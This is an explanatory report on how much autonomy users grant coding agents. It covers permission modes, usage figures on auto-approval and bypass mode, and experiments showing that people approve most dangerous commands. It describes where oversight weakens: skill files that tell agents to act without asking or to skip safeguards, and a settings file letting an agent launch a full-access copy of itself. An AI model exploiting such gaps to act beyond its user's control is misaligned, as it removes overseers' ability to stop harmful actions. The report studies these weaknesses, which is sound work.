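# How much autonomy users grant coding and computer-use agents

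## The question and the ways a user can authorise an agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It runs a command, edits a file or clicks a button, then uses the result to choose its next action, until it finishes or needs something from the user. Coding agents work on a programmer's files, while computer-use agents operate a browser, a desktop or online accounts on a person's behalf. Both kinds can ask permission before an action or go ahead without asking, and most products let the user choose between the two, at least in part. The empirical question is whether users keep approving each step or state a goal and let the agent run.

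How much autonomy users grant agents matters for safety. Under step-by-step approval, a person decides on each consequential action before it happens and can refuse one that would delete a database. If users keep reviewing actions this way, much of the worry about agents acting on their own applies to few real cases. Without that review, other safeguards have to prevent the harm.

### Two opposed expectations

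Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, takes the first view, that AI is an advanced tool people use to reach outcomes defined by their own goals, and that it should stay "firmly under human control". The test is whether the AI serves those goals, and it does not require a person to check each step.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in the early 2010s that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best serve an aim, but a tool then shows the action to a person, while an agent executes it. By this standard, a coding agent that shows every command and waits for approval is close to being a tool, and it becomes an agent when the user switches off those prompts.

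Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Karnofsky's proposal will not hold, because people will hand the steps over to the AI. One reason is that approving each step slows the work. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose an agent needs ten seconds to choose and run each action and its user needs ten seconds to read and approve it. The user accounts for half the time, so even an instantaneous model could only double the pace. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/*h*, where *h* is the person's present share of the total time. That share rises as agents get faster, so waiting for approval holds them back more. The other reason is that users want the task done for them. Gwern writes that people want to be at their destination without driving, not to get good advice from Google Maps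 about the route. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a web supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, likewise says that companies build agents because it makes business sense and because users want them.

Gwern's cases are high-frequency trading, airline cockpits, military drones and computer-assisted chess. Trading is about the most favourable case for the argument, because microseconds decide who profits there, whereas a programmer who spends a minute answering prompts loses only that minute. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift. Gwern also predicts that the more users trust a system, the less they will check its answers before acting on them, which does not depend on speed. In that case, users could keep clicking to approve actions out of habit after they had stopped checking them.

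In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace gives a reason to doubt the speed argument. An agent has a smoother interface than a person with a tool, but this matters mostly for brief, fast, unimportant tasks. The effort of fetching a calculator, for example, matters little in a large financial decision. So people might keep using tools, and keep deciding for themselves, when the stakes are high. This is harder to apply to coding agents, because even an important job breaks up into dozens of small actions, and a prompt for each one adds friction to the kind of brief task where Grace says it matters. Her reasoning suggests that people will keep approving the plan but stop approving individual commands.

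### One small task, and where a prompt can appear

A language model on its own can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that offers it tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an output with no such request. Each use of a tool is an action (technical sources say "tool call"). Because the program carries out the actions, it can hold one back and show the user a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that action.

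In its documentation for developers, Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, follows a user's request to fix the failing tests in a file named auth.ts. The agent runs the test suite and gets three failures. It reads auth.ts and the file that holds the tests. It edits auth.ts, runs the suite again, sees all three tests pass, and writes a closing message to that effect. The prompts the user meets along the way depend on the settings:

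| Action | Manual approval | Automatic acceptance of edits | The same, plus a standing permission for the test command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the test suite | prompt | prompt | none |
| Read two files | none | none | none |
| Edit auth.ts | prompt | none | none |
| Run the suite again | prompt | prompt | none |

If the user refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as the result of its request and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. In the last column, the user has gone from three prompts to none by changing two modest settings, without using the switch that turns prompts off. A session in which the agent acts without any manual approval is a case of full auto-approve, but it may be weak evidence of how much risk the user meant to take.

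In this report, a turn runs from when an agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so the whole repair above is one turn. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a large study of usage data, counts turns the same way. The company's developer documentation counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the same repair would be four turns. A session is one continuous exchange between a user and an agent, made up of turns.

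### The settings

Claude Code's step-by-step approval setting, Manual mode, prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic exempts reading files in the project folder and other commands that change nothing. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable policy named `untrusted`. OpenAI says that under this policy Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set.

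Automatic acceptance of edits removes the prompts for changes to files in the project folder but keeps them for most other commands. Anthropic recommends it to people who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each one. In Claude Code, the setting also covers a few common file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files. In plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan without editing the source files. When accepting the plan, the user also chooses whether to approve edits individually or let the agent proceed without those approvals.

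An allow rule is a standing permission that lets every matching action run without a prompt. It can cover a single command, such as `npm test`, or any shell command, and a rule that broad effectively removes the prompts. Users can also write rules that force a prompt or block an action. In Claude Code, a blocking rule applies in every mode.

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, without requiring a decision about each action. On a user's own machine, the operating system enforces these limits. OpenAI describes Codex's security as two layers, a sandbox that determines what the agent can technically do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask. Under the `on-request` policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only when it needs to go beyond it, so prompts are few and each concerns something out of the ordinary.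 The sandbox does not protect what is inside it, and Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can still delete the user's working directory.

With automated review, a second AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Claude Code calls this auto mode. In Codex, the user reviews actions by default but can pass eligible approval prompts to a reviewing agent. OpenAI says this agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact of the action.

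Bypass mode turns off ordinary permission prompts, with no reviewer in their place. In Claude Code, the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` starts it, and the first time a user enables it interactively, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what follows. Anthropic tells users to confine it to isolated environments. Even there, a few prompts still appear by default, such as when Claude Code recognises that a command would delete the home directory. The Codex equivalent, full access, sets the approval policy to `never` and removes the sandbox.

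The last case is a run with no user present, such as when a company's build system starts an agent whenever someone submits code. Nobody is there to answer prompts, so someone has to authorise the agent's actions beforehand. By default, Claude Code denies any action in such a run that would have needed approval, unless an allow rule or some other advance arrangement covers it. The term "unattended run" is broader and covers any work an agent does while nobody is watching or answering prompts, including an ordinary session whose user has gone to lunch.

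### Four things a person may supply

The settings govern permission, which is only one of the things people mean by having a human in charge. It helps to distinguish four of these meanings.

- **The goal** is the request itself. It can be tight, like the repair of one test file, or as loose as "improve this codebase", which leaves the agent to choose most of what it attempts.
- **Permission for each step** is a yes or no before an action runs. An allow rule grants it in advance for a class of actions, and bypass mode grants it for nearly everything.
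- **Attention while the work runs** means that somebody is following along and could step in. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to do so: the Escape key cancels the action in progress, and a typed correction reaches the model before its next step.
- **Review of the result** happens after the agent stops, when a person reads the changed lines or tries out the program.

A user can approve an agent's actions, watch it work, or review its changes afterwards without doing the others. One user clicks yes forty times while reading email, giving permission without paying attention. Another runs the agent in bypass mode, which skips the permission prompts, but watches every line of output. A third leaves the agent running overnight and reviews its changes in the morning. A fourth gives the agent only a goal and puts its changes into use without reading them.

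A user can refuse an action beforehand, interrupt it, or review it afterwards, and for some actions the timing determines whether the user's response is of any use. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, so a user who dislikes the edit at review can restore the old version. Anthropic notes that snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployed services. If an agent tried to drop a production database, only a refusal beforehand or a very quick interruption would help.

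Much of the disagreement over whether AI stays a tool is about which of the four ways of authorising an agent matters. Margaryan's criterion requires the user to set the goal, while Karnofsky's requires the user to approve each step. A programmer who gives precise instructions and turns off every permission prompt is therefore using a tool by Margaryan's criterion and an agent by Karnofsky's. Gwern predicts that users will stop approving each step because it is slow, and will review less as their trust grows, which would still leave them setting the goal. Evidence that people have stopped approving actions would therefore support one part of Gwern's forecast but would not affect Margaryan's position.

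### Autonomy as a property of a deployment

An agent's autonomy depends on more than the model inside it. Anthropic's usage study treats autonomy as "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design. The same model can ask about every action and then stop asking after the user changes a setting with a keypress. Autonomy is also separate from the tools an agent has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an unsupervised agent with few tools has high autonomy even though it can do little, while an agent with broad access that keeps asking has low autonomy even though it can do a great deal.

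Sometimes the product alone determines how much autonomy an agent has. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, so users could not choose to approve the agent's steps there.

Engineers have graded automation since Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history through to the levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for AI agents by the user's remaining role. An operator directs every action, and a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice when the agent requests it, an approver hears from the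 agent only when a step is risky or has failed, and an observer can watch and use an emergency switch.

Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from January 2025, at the collaborator level despite its name, because user and agent could pass control back and forth and the user could take over at any time. They place Devin, Manus and SWE-agent, which did coding or general computer work, at the approver level, where they note the problem of "user disengagement and meaningless approvals". Defaults differed among the coding agents that ran on a programmer's own machine. Claude Code started every user in Manual mode, a default that Anthropic kept until it moved to automated review in 2026. Early versions of Codex had a single setting with three options, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*, lists as suggest, auto-edit and full-auto.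 By August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), Codex by default edited files and ran commands in the working directory without asking, and needed approval only to leave that directory or use the network. A new Codex user that summer therefore got fewer prompts by default than a new Claude Code user.

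## How many users turn approval off

Anthropic has published most of the usage data on who turns approval off. Its February 2026 study uses data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can link requests and follow a whole session, and from its public API, through which other companies build agents on its models. The API data is broader but less detailed because Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same agent, so it took a random sample of 998,481 actions and examined each one separately. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so they had Claude judge how complex each task was and whether a person seemed to be involved, and checked those judgements against internal data where they could.

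The study covers late 2025 to early 2026 and only one provider, Anthropic, which sells the product it measured. Claude Code users overwhelmingly write software, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the API actions. Some of these actions probably came from security tests, which Anthropic couldn't separate from real work.

### Auto-approval among new and experienced users

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions in full auto-approve, without any manual approval. The share rose gradually with experience and passed 40% by 750 sessions. These figures cover interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, when new users still started in Manual mode.

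Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so given the sign-up date, anyone with 750 sessions had reached that number within five months, averaging about five a day, including weekends. The "over 40%" figure therefore describes people who use Claude Code more or less all day. Even these users approved something by hand in more than half of their sessions.

As the auth.ts example showed, a session can pass without prompts even when nobody has turned on bypass mode. In some sessions the user may only have asked a question about the code, which the agent answered by reading files, and Anthropic doesn't explain in its article how it counts those. So the 20% figure for newer users doesn't mean that they deliberately switched off the safeguards in a fifth of their sessions.

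### The settings in June 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures. In it, Anthropic argues for replacing manual approval with automated review, so the company had a reason to choose figures that show users avoiding the prompts. The table lists them alongside the February result.

| Figure | Share of what | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 20%, rising to over 40% | Interactive sessions, grouped by the user's experience | No manual approval during the session |
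| 49.5% | Active command-line users | The user wrote an allow rule for shell commands |
| 5% | Either those users or only the rule-writers | A rule allows any shell command |
| 43% | Either those users or only the rule-writers | A rule allows any command for an interpreter such as Python |
| 62% | Users | The user has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | The session started in bypass mode |

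An interpreter is a program that runs code in a particular language, such as Python. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` lets an agent run any Python program it writes, including one that deletes files, contacts a server or starts other programs. Anthropic treats such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, 48% of users have a very broad rule. Only 49.5% have any rule, so 97% of rule-writers would have a very broad one, and hardly any would have only narrow rules, such as one allowing `npm test`. If they are shares of rule-writers, about 24% of all users have a very broad rule (48% of 49.5%).

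Data from outside Anthropic weakly supports the lower number. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any command for Node (which runs JavaScript), and 2.6% allowed the agent to open a shell and run anything in it. At most 31.5% of the files therefore contained any of these rules, far below 97%. But each file covers one project, and a developer with several projects needs a broad rule in only one of them to count in Anthropic's figure. UpGuard also published in January, five months before Anthropic's snapshot, so its data can't settle which number is right.

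Of the files UpGuard collected, 22.2% let the agent delete files with `rm` without asking, and 19.7% let it send code to a remote repository. UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), presented a share of files as a share of developers. One developer can leave several files, and most leave none because the usual practice is to keep these files out of shared repositories. Permission to delete files is also much narrower than unrestricted access. Claude Code itself suggested some of the rules, since it offers to add one when a user keeps approving similar commands. Perhaps more telling, only 1.1% of the files contained a rule blocking anything, although users may keep such rules in a settings file that UpGuard didn't collect.

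#### Users and sessions

The difference between users and sessions can be just as large. Suppose 100 people use an agent in a given week. Ten run 30 sessions each and the other ninety run two each, for a total of 480. If four of the heavy users always start in bypass mode, they account for 120 sessions, or 25% of the total, although they are only 4% of the users. The share would also be 25% if all 100 users chose bypass mode for a quarter of their sessions, and Anthropic's figure is consistent with both cases.

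In the example, the heaviest 10% of users run 62.5% of the sessions. Real usage seems to be at least as lopsided. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its most engaged 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) over four weeks.

The percentages also can't be added together, because the 49.5% who wrote a rule and the 62% who used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" are largely the same sort of people and may often be the same people. If both figures describe the same population, the share who did at least one of these things is between 62% and 100%. The 62% includes anyone who tried bypass mode once, months ago, in a disposable container, or who clicked "don't ask again" for a single harmless command.

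The two studies don't show a trend, because they measure different things. Autonomy appears to fall if June's 25% is compared with February's 40%, and to rise modestly if it is compared with February's 20%. The February figures count sessions without approvals by any route, at a given level of experience. The June figure counts sessions that started in one particular mode, across all users. A session with a broad allow rule and no prompts would count toward the February figures but not the June one.

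The user population had also changed. Anthropic says Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming software, surveyed over 15,000 developers between May and July and found that 39% used Claude Code at work. It infers that advanced users of agents no longer make up most of Claude Code's audience. An influx of beginners can lower the average even if every individual user grants more autonomy over time.

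Of the June figures, only the share of users with allow rules comes with a rate of change. Anthropic found that it was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about a year, so the growth must slow at some point.

#### What bypass mode leaves in place

The 25% of sessions in bypass mode are the clearest sign of people turning approval off, because the mode exists for that purpose. Downloaded projects shouldn't account for these sessions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings files can't start a session in bypass mode, and if they specify it, the session starts in Manual mode.

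The risk in those sessions is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't report how many of them ran in the isolated environments it recommends. A developer who bypasses the prompts inside a throwaway machine still keeps the agent away from anything valuable. On a work laptop with access to a production database, the same setting removes the last check on actions that could damage it.

The June snapshot was also one of the last in which users had to change a default to turn approval off. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user had chosen another default. From then on, a session without approval prompts may mean only that the user kept the default.

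### Human involvement in agents built on the API

Anthropic can't see the permission settings of agents that other companies build on its models, so it measured how many of the agents' actions showed some form of human involvement. Across all tasks, 73% did. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Separately, 80% of actions came from agents with at least one kind of safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

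"Some form of human involvement" is much looser than approval. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. A conversation can contain text written by a person, such as a customer message that the agent is sorting, without anybody directing the work. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper bounds, which means that at least 13% of actions on the simplest tasks, 33% on the most complex and 27% overall had no visible human involvement.

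The upper bound covers only the oversight visible in the records of the agents' actions. A company may have its staff review an agent's output in a system that Anthropic never sees, so the true level of oversight could be higher than the bound.

Sampling by action also favours long jobs. A run with 500 edits has 500 chances to enter the sample, compared with one for a run that answers a question with a single search. If long jobs get less supervision, the share of jobs with a person involved is higher than 73%.

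Anthropic gives two explanations for the gap between simple and complex tasks. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Anthropic can't test the second explanation on API data because it doesn't know how long each person has been a user. The gap is consistent with Katja Grace's expectation that people keep deciding for themselves when the stakes are high, because complex tasks aren't necessarily high-stakes. A one-line change to a payment system can do more harm than writing a compiler in an empty folder, even though the compiler is much harder to write.

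### Loosened oversight in shared skill files

Skills can also affect whether an agent stops to ask, whatever the user's settings. They are reusable packages of instructions that developers share and that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, searched skill files for instructions that reduce human control, such as telling the agent to act without asking or to skip a safeguard. They started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories, about half of them exact copies, and kept 1.53 million distinct files in English.

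An estimated 5.8% of files (some 88,000) contained at least one instruction that loosens oversight, and 16.9% contained at least one that tightens it. These shares are estimates because a classifier, trained on 2,097 hand-labelled passages, labelled the rest. On a test set, 70% of the passages it flagged as loosening oversight did so, and it found 61% of all the passages that did. At those rates, there would be about 115 passages that loosen oversight for every 100 flagged (100 × 0.70 / 0.61), which is why the paper considers 5.8% more likely to be too low than too high.

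In the hand-labelled sample, 70.1% of the loosening instructions applied unconditionally (95% confidence interval roughly 64% to 76%). The rest applied only in certain cases, such as automated builds or after the user had given authorisation. The 70.1% is a share of instructions, so it does not mean that 70% of skill files or agents run without oversight. According to Sanko and Tian, most of the instructions are there to let a workflow run without interruption and are not malicious.

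The instructions spread from a small number of sources. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening instructions account for half of all copies of such skills. People who adapt a skill rarely change its instructions about oversight, which were the same as the original's in 93.4% of edited versions. Copying doesn't make loosening more common overall, since loosening instructions appear in 5.8% of distinct files and 5.4% of all files, counting copies. But thousands of people have adopted a few authors' choices about oversight, probably often without noticing.

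An instruction in a skill can't by itself switch off a permission prompt that the surrounding program enforces. But it can remove a check that exists only because another instruction requires it, and it can lead the agent to run commands with their own confirmation prompts turned off. A user in Manual mode may therefore have less oversight than the setting suggests. The number of users affected is unknown, because Sanko and Tian counted files on GitHub, not the agents that load them.

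### Codex, Cursor and other agents

No one seems to have published figures like Anthropic's for outside users of other coding agents. OpenAI comes closest, with data on its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's internal token use in the Codex desktop app came from sessions with automated review. It also reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, the same broad rule that Claude Code users write. One settings file gave Codex standing permission to launch another copy of itself with the `--yolo` flag, which gives that copy full access. These users build the product, so their habits may be weak evidence of how its customers behave.

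*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's large study of Codex usage, doesn't show how many users turn approval off. Its main findings concern adoption, task size and parallel work. It reports that weekly active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026 and that over 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

Cursor's documentation from June 2026, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), lists three options: automated review, a list of allowed actions and a mode called Run Everything. Cursor publishes data on its users' tokens and parallel agents but doesn't break it down by mode. Figures on approval settings in GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI are hard to find, if GitHub and Google have released any. Outsiders with access to usage records don't always report permission modes either. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch)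 used Claude Code telemetry from companies to measure the share of time in which a person was active, but not which permission mode they had chosen.

Even with data from every company, a simple ranking would be misleading, because a Codex user who keeps approvals on may approve far fewer steps than a Claude Code user who does the same. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox, where they needed no approval. Only the other 720 would have interrupted a user in manual approval mode.

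Developers appear more cautious in surveys, which aren't tied to one product. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 36% of respondents said they never let agents work without intervention, and 24% said they rarely do. The rest chose "sometimes" (19%), "often" (15%) or "mostly" (6%). SecurityBrief reports that the sample was 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries. It also reports that 63% answered "rarely or never", but the figures for those two answers in Stack Overflow's chart add up to 60%.

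This conflicts with the settings data less than it seems to, because the survey asked about agents at work in general, and a person can intervene without approving each step. The "often" answer describes letting agents work autonomously while closely monitoring them and sometimes stopping them. A developer who has allowed all Python commands but watches the screen could truthfully choose it, or even "rarely". Respondents may also overstate how careful they are, and their answers can't be checked against the settings data, which come from different people.

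### Is it trust?

Anthropic interprets the rise from 20% to over 40% as "a steady accumulation of trust". That would fit Gwern's prediction that people check less as they trust more. But the figures compare inexperienced users with experienced ones, and several other processes would produce the same rise.

One is that the people who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose there are two kinds of user and neither ever changes. Hands-off users auto-approve 60% of their sessions and careful users 10%. If hands-off users make up a fifth of beginners, the average is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If they make up three-fifths of those who reach 750 sessions, the average is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. This would produce the whole rise without anyone coming to trust the agent more. For the mix to change this much, hands-off users would have to be six times as likely as careful ones to reach 750 sessions.

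A factor of six is large but perhaps plausible, since reaching 750 sessions means running five a day for five months. Heavy users often run several agents at once. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Someone running four agents accumulates sessions quickly and has good reason to avoid prompts from all four. My guess is that selection explains only part of the rise, but the published figures don't show how much.

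Anthropic suggests that, because new users started in Manual mode, some of the change may only be people setting up the product as they always wanted it. Allow rules also persist, so a developer who clicks "don't ask again" for each new kind of command will see fewer prompts each week and eventually none, without changing their standard for what to approve. The effect of experience is also hard to separate from the effect of time. Among people who joined after September 2025, the 750th session came months after the first, and by then both the models and Claude Code had changed.

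For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Two interviewees said that they grant more as they gain experience with particular agents or models, which fits the trust explanation. In the survey, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, but 82.2% were more willing in a controlled or isolated environment and 81.3% when the agent's access had clear bounds. An experienced user who has learned to set up a container might therefore auto-approve more without trusting the agent any further.

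One interviewee, who sometimes goes straight to bypassing permissions, was impatient with the prompts and complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 22.4% refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), in which participants could write standing rules in advance and set most of them to "ask". Both groups are small, and Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages are rough. Even so, they suggest that not everyone moves towards full autonomy as trust grows.

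Anthropic could test the trust explanation by looking at the first 50 sessions of users who reached 750. If those users auto-approved around 40% of their early sessions, the rise comes from which users stayed. If they started near 20%, the same people changed their behaviour, and trust would remain a possible explanation, alongside accumulated rules, better isolation and newer models. Anthropic's article doesn't report that comparison.

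## Whether users read what they approve

Even the heaviest Claude Code users approve something by hand in more than half of their sessions, but clicking to approve a request doesn't show that the user read it. A user who leaves permission prompts on but stops reading them gets little more protection than a user in bypass mode.

### Approval rates

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the share at 97%. It attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after answering many similar prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but sees the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

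Anthropic doesn't say which users or what period either figure covers, so the rise in approvals from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing, or different people may have been answering the prompts.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless. Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, 5 of which are dangerous. A reviewer who reads every command and rejects only the dangerous ones still approves 99.5%, half a percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything without reading.

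At a 97% approval rate, users refuse 30 commands in 1,000, six times as many as the perfect reviewer in this example. At least 25 of the refused commands would be safe ones, which users perhaps refused because they had nothing to do with the task. The 30 could include all five dangerous commands or none of them. The approval rate would be strong evidence of poor review only if dangerous commands were much more common. If 10% of commands were dangerous, a 97% approval rate would mean that users approved at least 70 of every 100 dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't estimate the share of commands that are dangerous.

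Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual prompts. So users don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. The difference fits Katja Grace's reasoning, which suggested that people would keep deciding on the plan but stop deciding on each command.

Still, the gap overstates the difference in attention. There are many reasonable ways to restructure a program, and a user who wants a different one will reject a safe plan, often just to have it revised. A request to run the tests usually has only one sensible answer. Users who ask for a plan have also chosen to look at it, whereas permission prompts appear whether users want them or not.

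### A dangerous command among routine ones

To tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one, researchers need a prompt that the user should refuse. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic also tested automated review on the same commands.

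The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that automated review allowed. That leaves 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that both allowed.

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
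| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and automated review would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than automated review stopped alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that automated review blocked (137 of 937) but only about 5% of those it missed (6 of 116), possibly because the missed commands looked less alarming.

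There were enough testers that chance can't explain their low refusal rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated review refused during the experiment. A reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything, but that would make the review useless. This matters less for the testers, because people who approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands are unlikely to have refused many safe ones.

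#### How much of this is fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automated review caught the same share however long the session had run. The drop in the testers' refusals is direct evidence of approval fatigue in people using a coding agent, though part of it may come from who reached the later prompts. If the testers who clicked through fastest also got through the most prompts, the late group would refuse less even if nobody had tired. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

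Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the approvals. If every tester had refused at the early rate, there would have been about 179 refusals instead of 143, and about 870 people would still have approved a dangerous command. They may have already had a habit of clicking "yes", failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm, and shorter sessions would not help with any of these.

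The average of 13.6% also depends on how many testers saw the dangerous command early. A developer who answers hundreds of prompts in a day sees most of them after the fiftieth, so the 5% figure may be more relevant. In the earlier example with five dangerous commands in 1,000, a reviewer who refused 5% of dangerous commands would usually catch none of the five.

Researchers studied habituation to security warnings long before coding agents existed. Egelman (2012) presented a laboratory experiment in which 17% of participants looked at an Android app's permissions while installing it and 42% didn't know the permissions existed. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and only partly recovered overnight, but it fell less when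 the warnings kept changing their appearance. Vance and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment much like Anthropic's, in which the text of a dialog changed after a rapid series of repetitions and only 14% of users noticed at once. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown during ordinary browsing. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of warnings about malware and phishing, which were almost always right, but through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, many of which were false alarms. Permission prompts from a coding agent mostly concern harmless commands, so they are probably closer to the warnings about insecure connections.

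#### Objections to the experiment

The code belonged to the study, so the testers had nothing of their own to lose and less reason to read the prompts than a developer working on a company laptop. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment that gives some idea of how much this matters. In it, 57 people saw a browser warning while logging in to a bank's website. Of those who used their own passwords, 36% clicked through, compared with 53% of all participants, most of whom were playing a role with fake passwords.

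Reducing the testers' 86.4% approval rate in the same proportion gives about 59%. This correction is crude because it applies a ratio from a small study of browser warnings to coding agents. Even with it, more than half of the testers would have approved the dangerous command.

Some testers may have read more carefully because someone was watching, while others may have concentrated on finishing the coding task, which they presumably thought was what was being evaluated. In another browser study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to complete the task. Overall, the artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. However, few of them can have gone through months of uneventful prompts, as regular users have.

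It also isn't clear how many of the testers were experienced developers. Anthropic's article calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption of its chart, as reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog, calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line could read a destructive command carefully and still not realise that it was destructive.

Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It published the experiment a week before it made automated review the default, and it hasn't published the list of dangerous commands. A favourable choice of commands could easily raise the automated reviewer's 89%, because Anthropic knows what its reviewer is good at catching. The same choice seems less likely to explain the testers' 13.6%, since clearly dangerous commands should be easy for people to catch too. Willison, who asked for independent confirmation of other claims in the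 same article, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but pointed out that automated review still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

So the figure is probably higher than 13.6% for developers working on their own projects, but it would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be dependable. A better test would insert harmless fake commands into the real sessions of users who had agreed in advance, much as companies send staff fake phishing emails.

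Such a test could also use more than one fake command per person. Anthropic used only one, so its result doesn't show whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt and would catch any dangerous command while the rest read nothing, or whether everyone reads now and then and has about a one-in-seven chance of catching any given command. If a careful minority does read every prompt, manual approval is a real safeguard for them, and taking it away would do harm. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who approves every action carefully, automated review is "arguably a regression".

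### What developers say about their own reading

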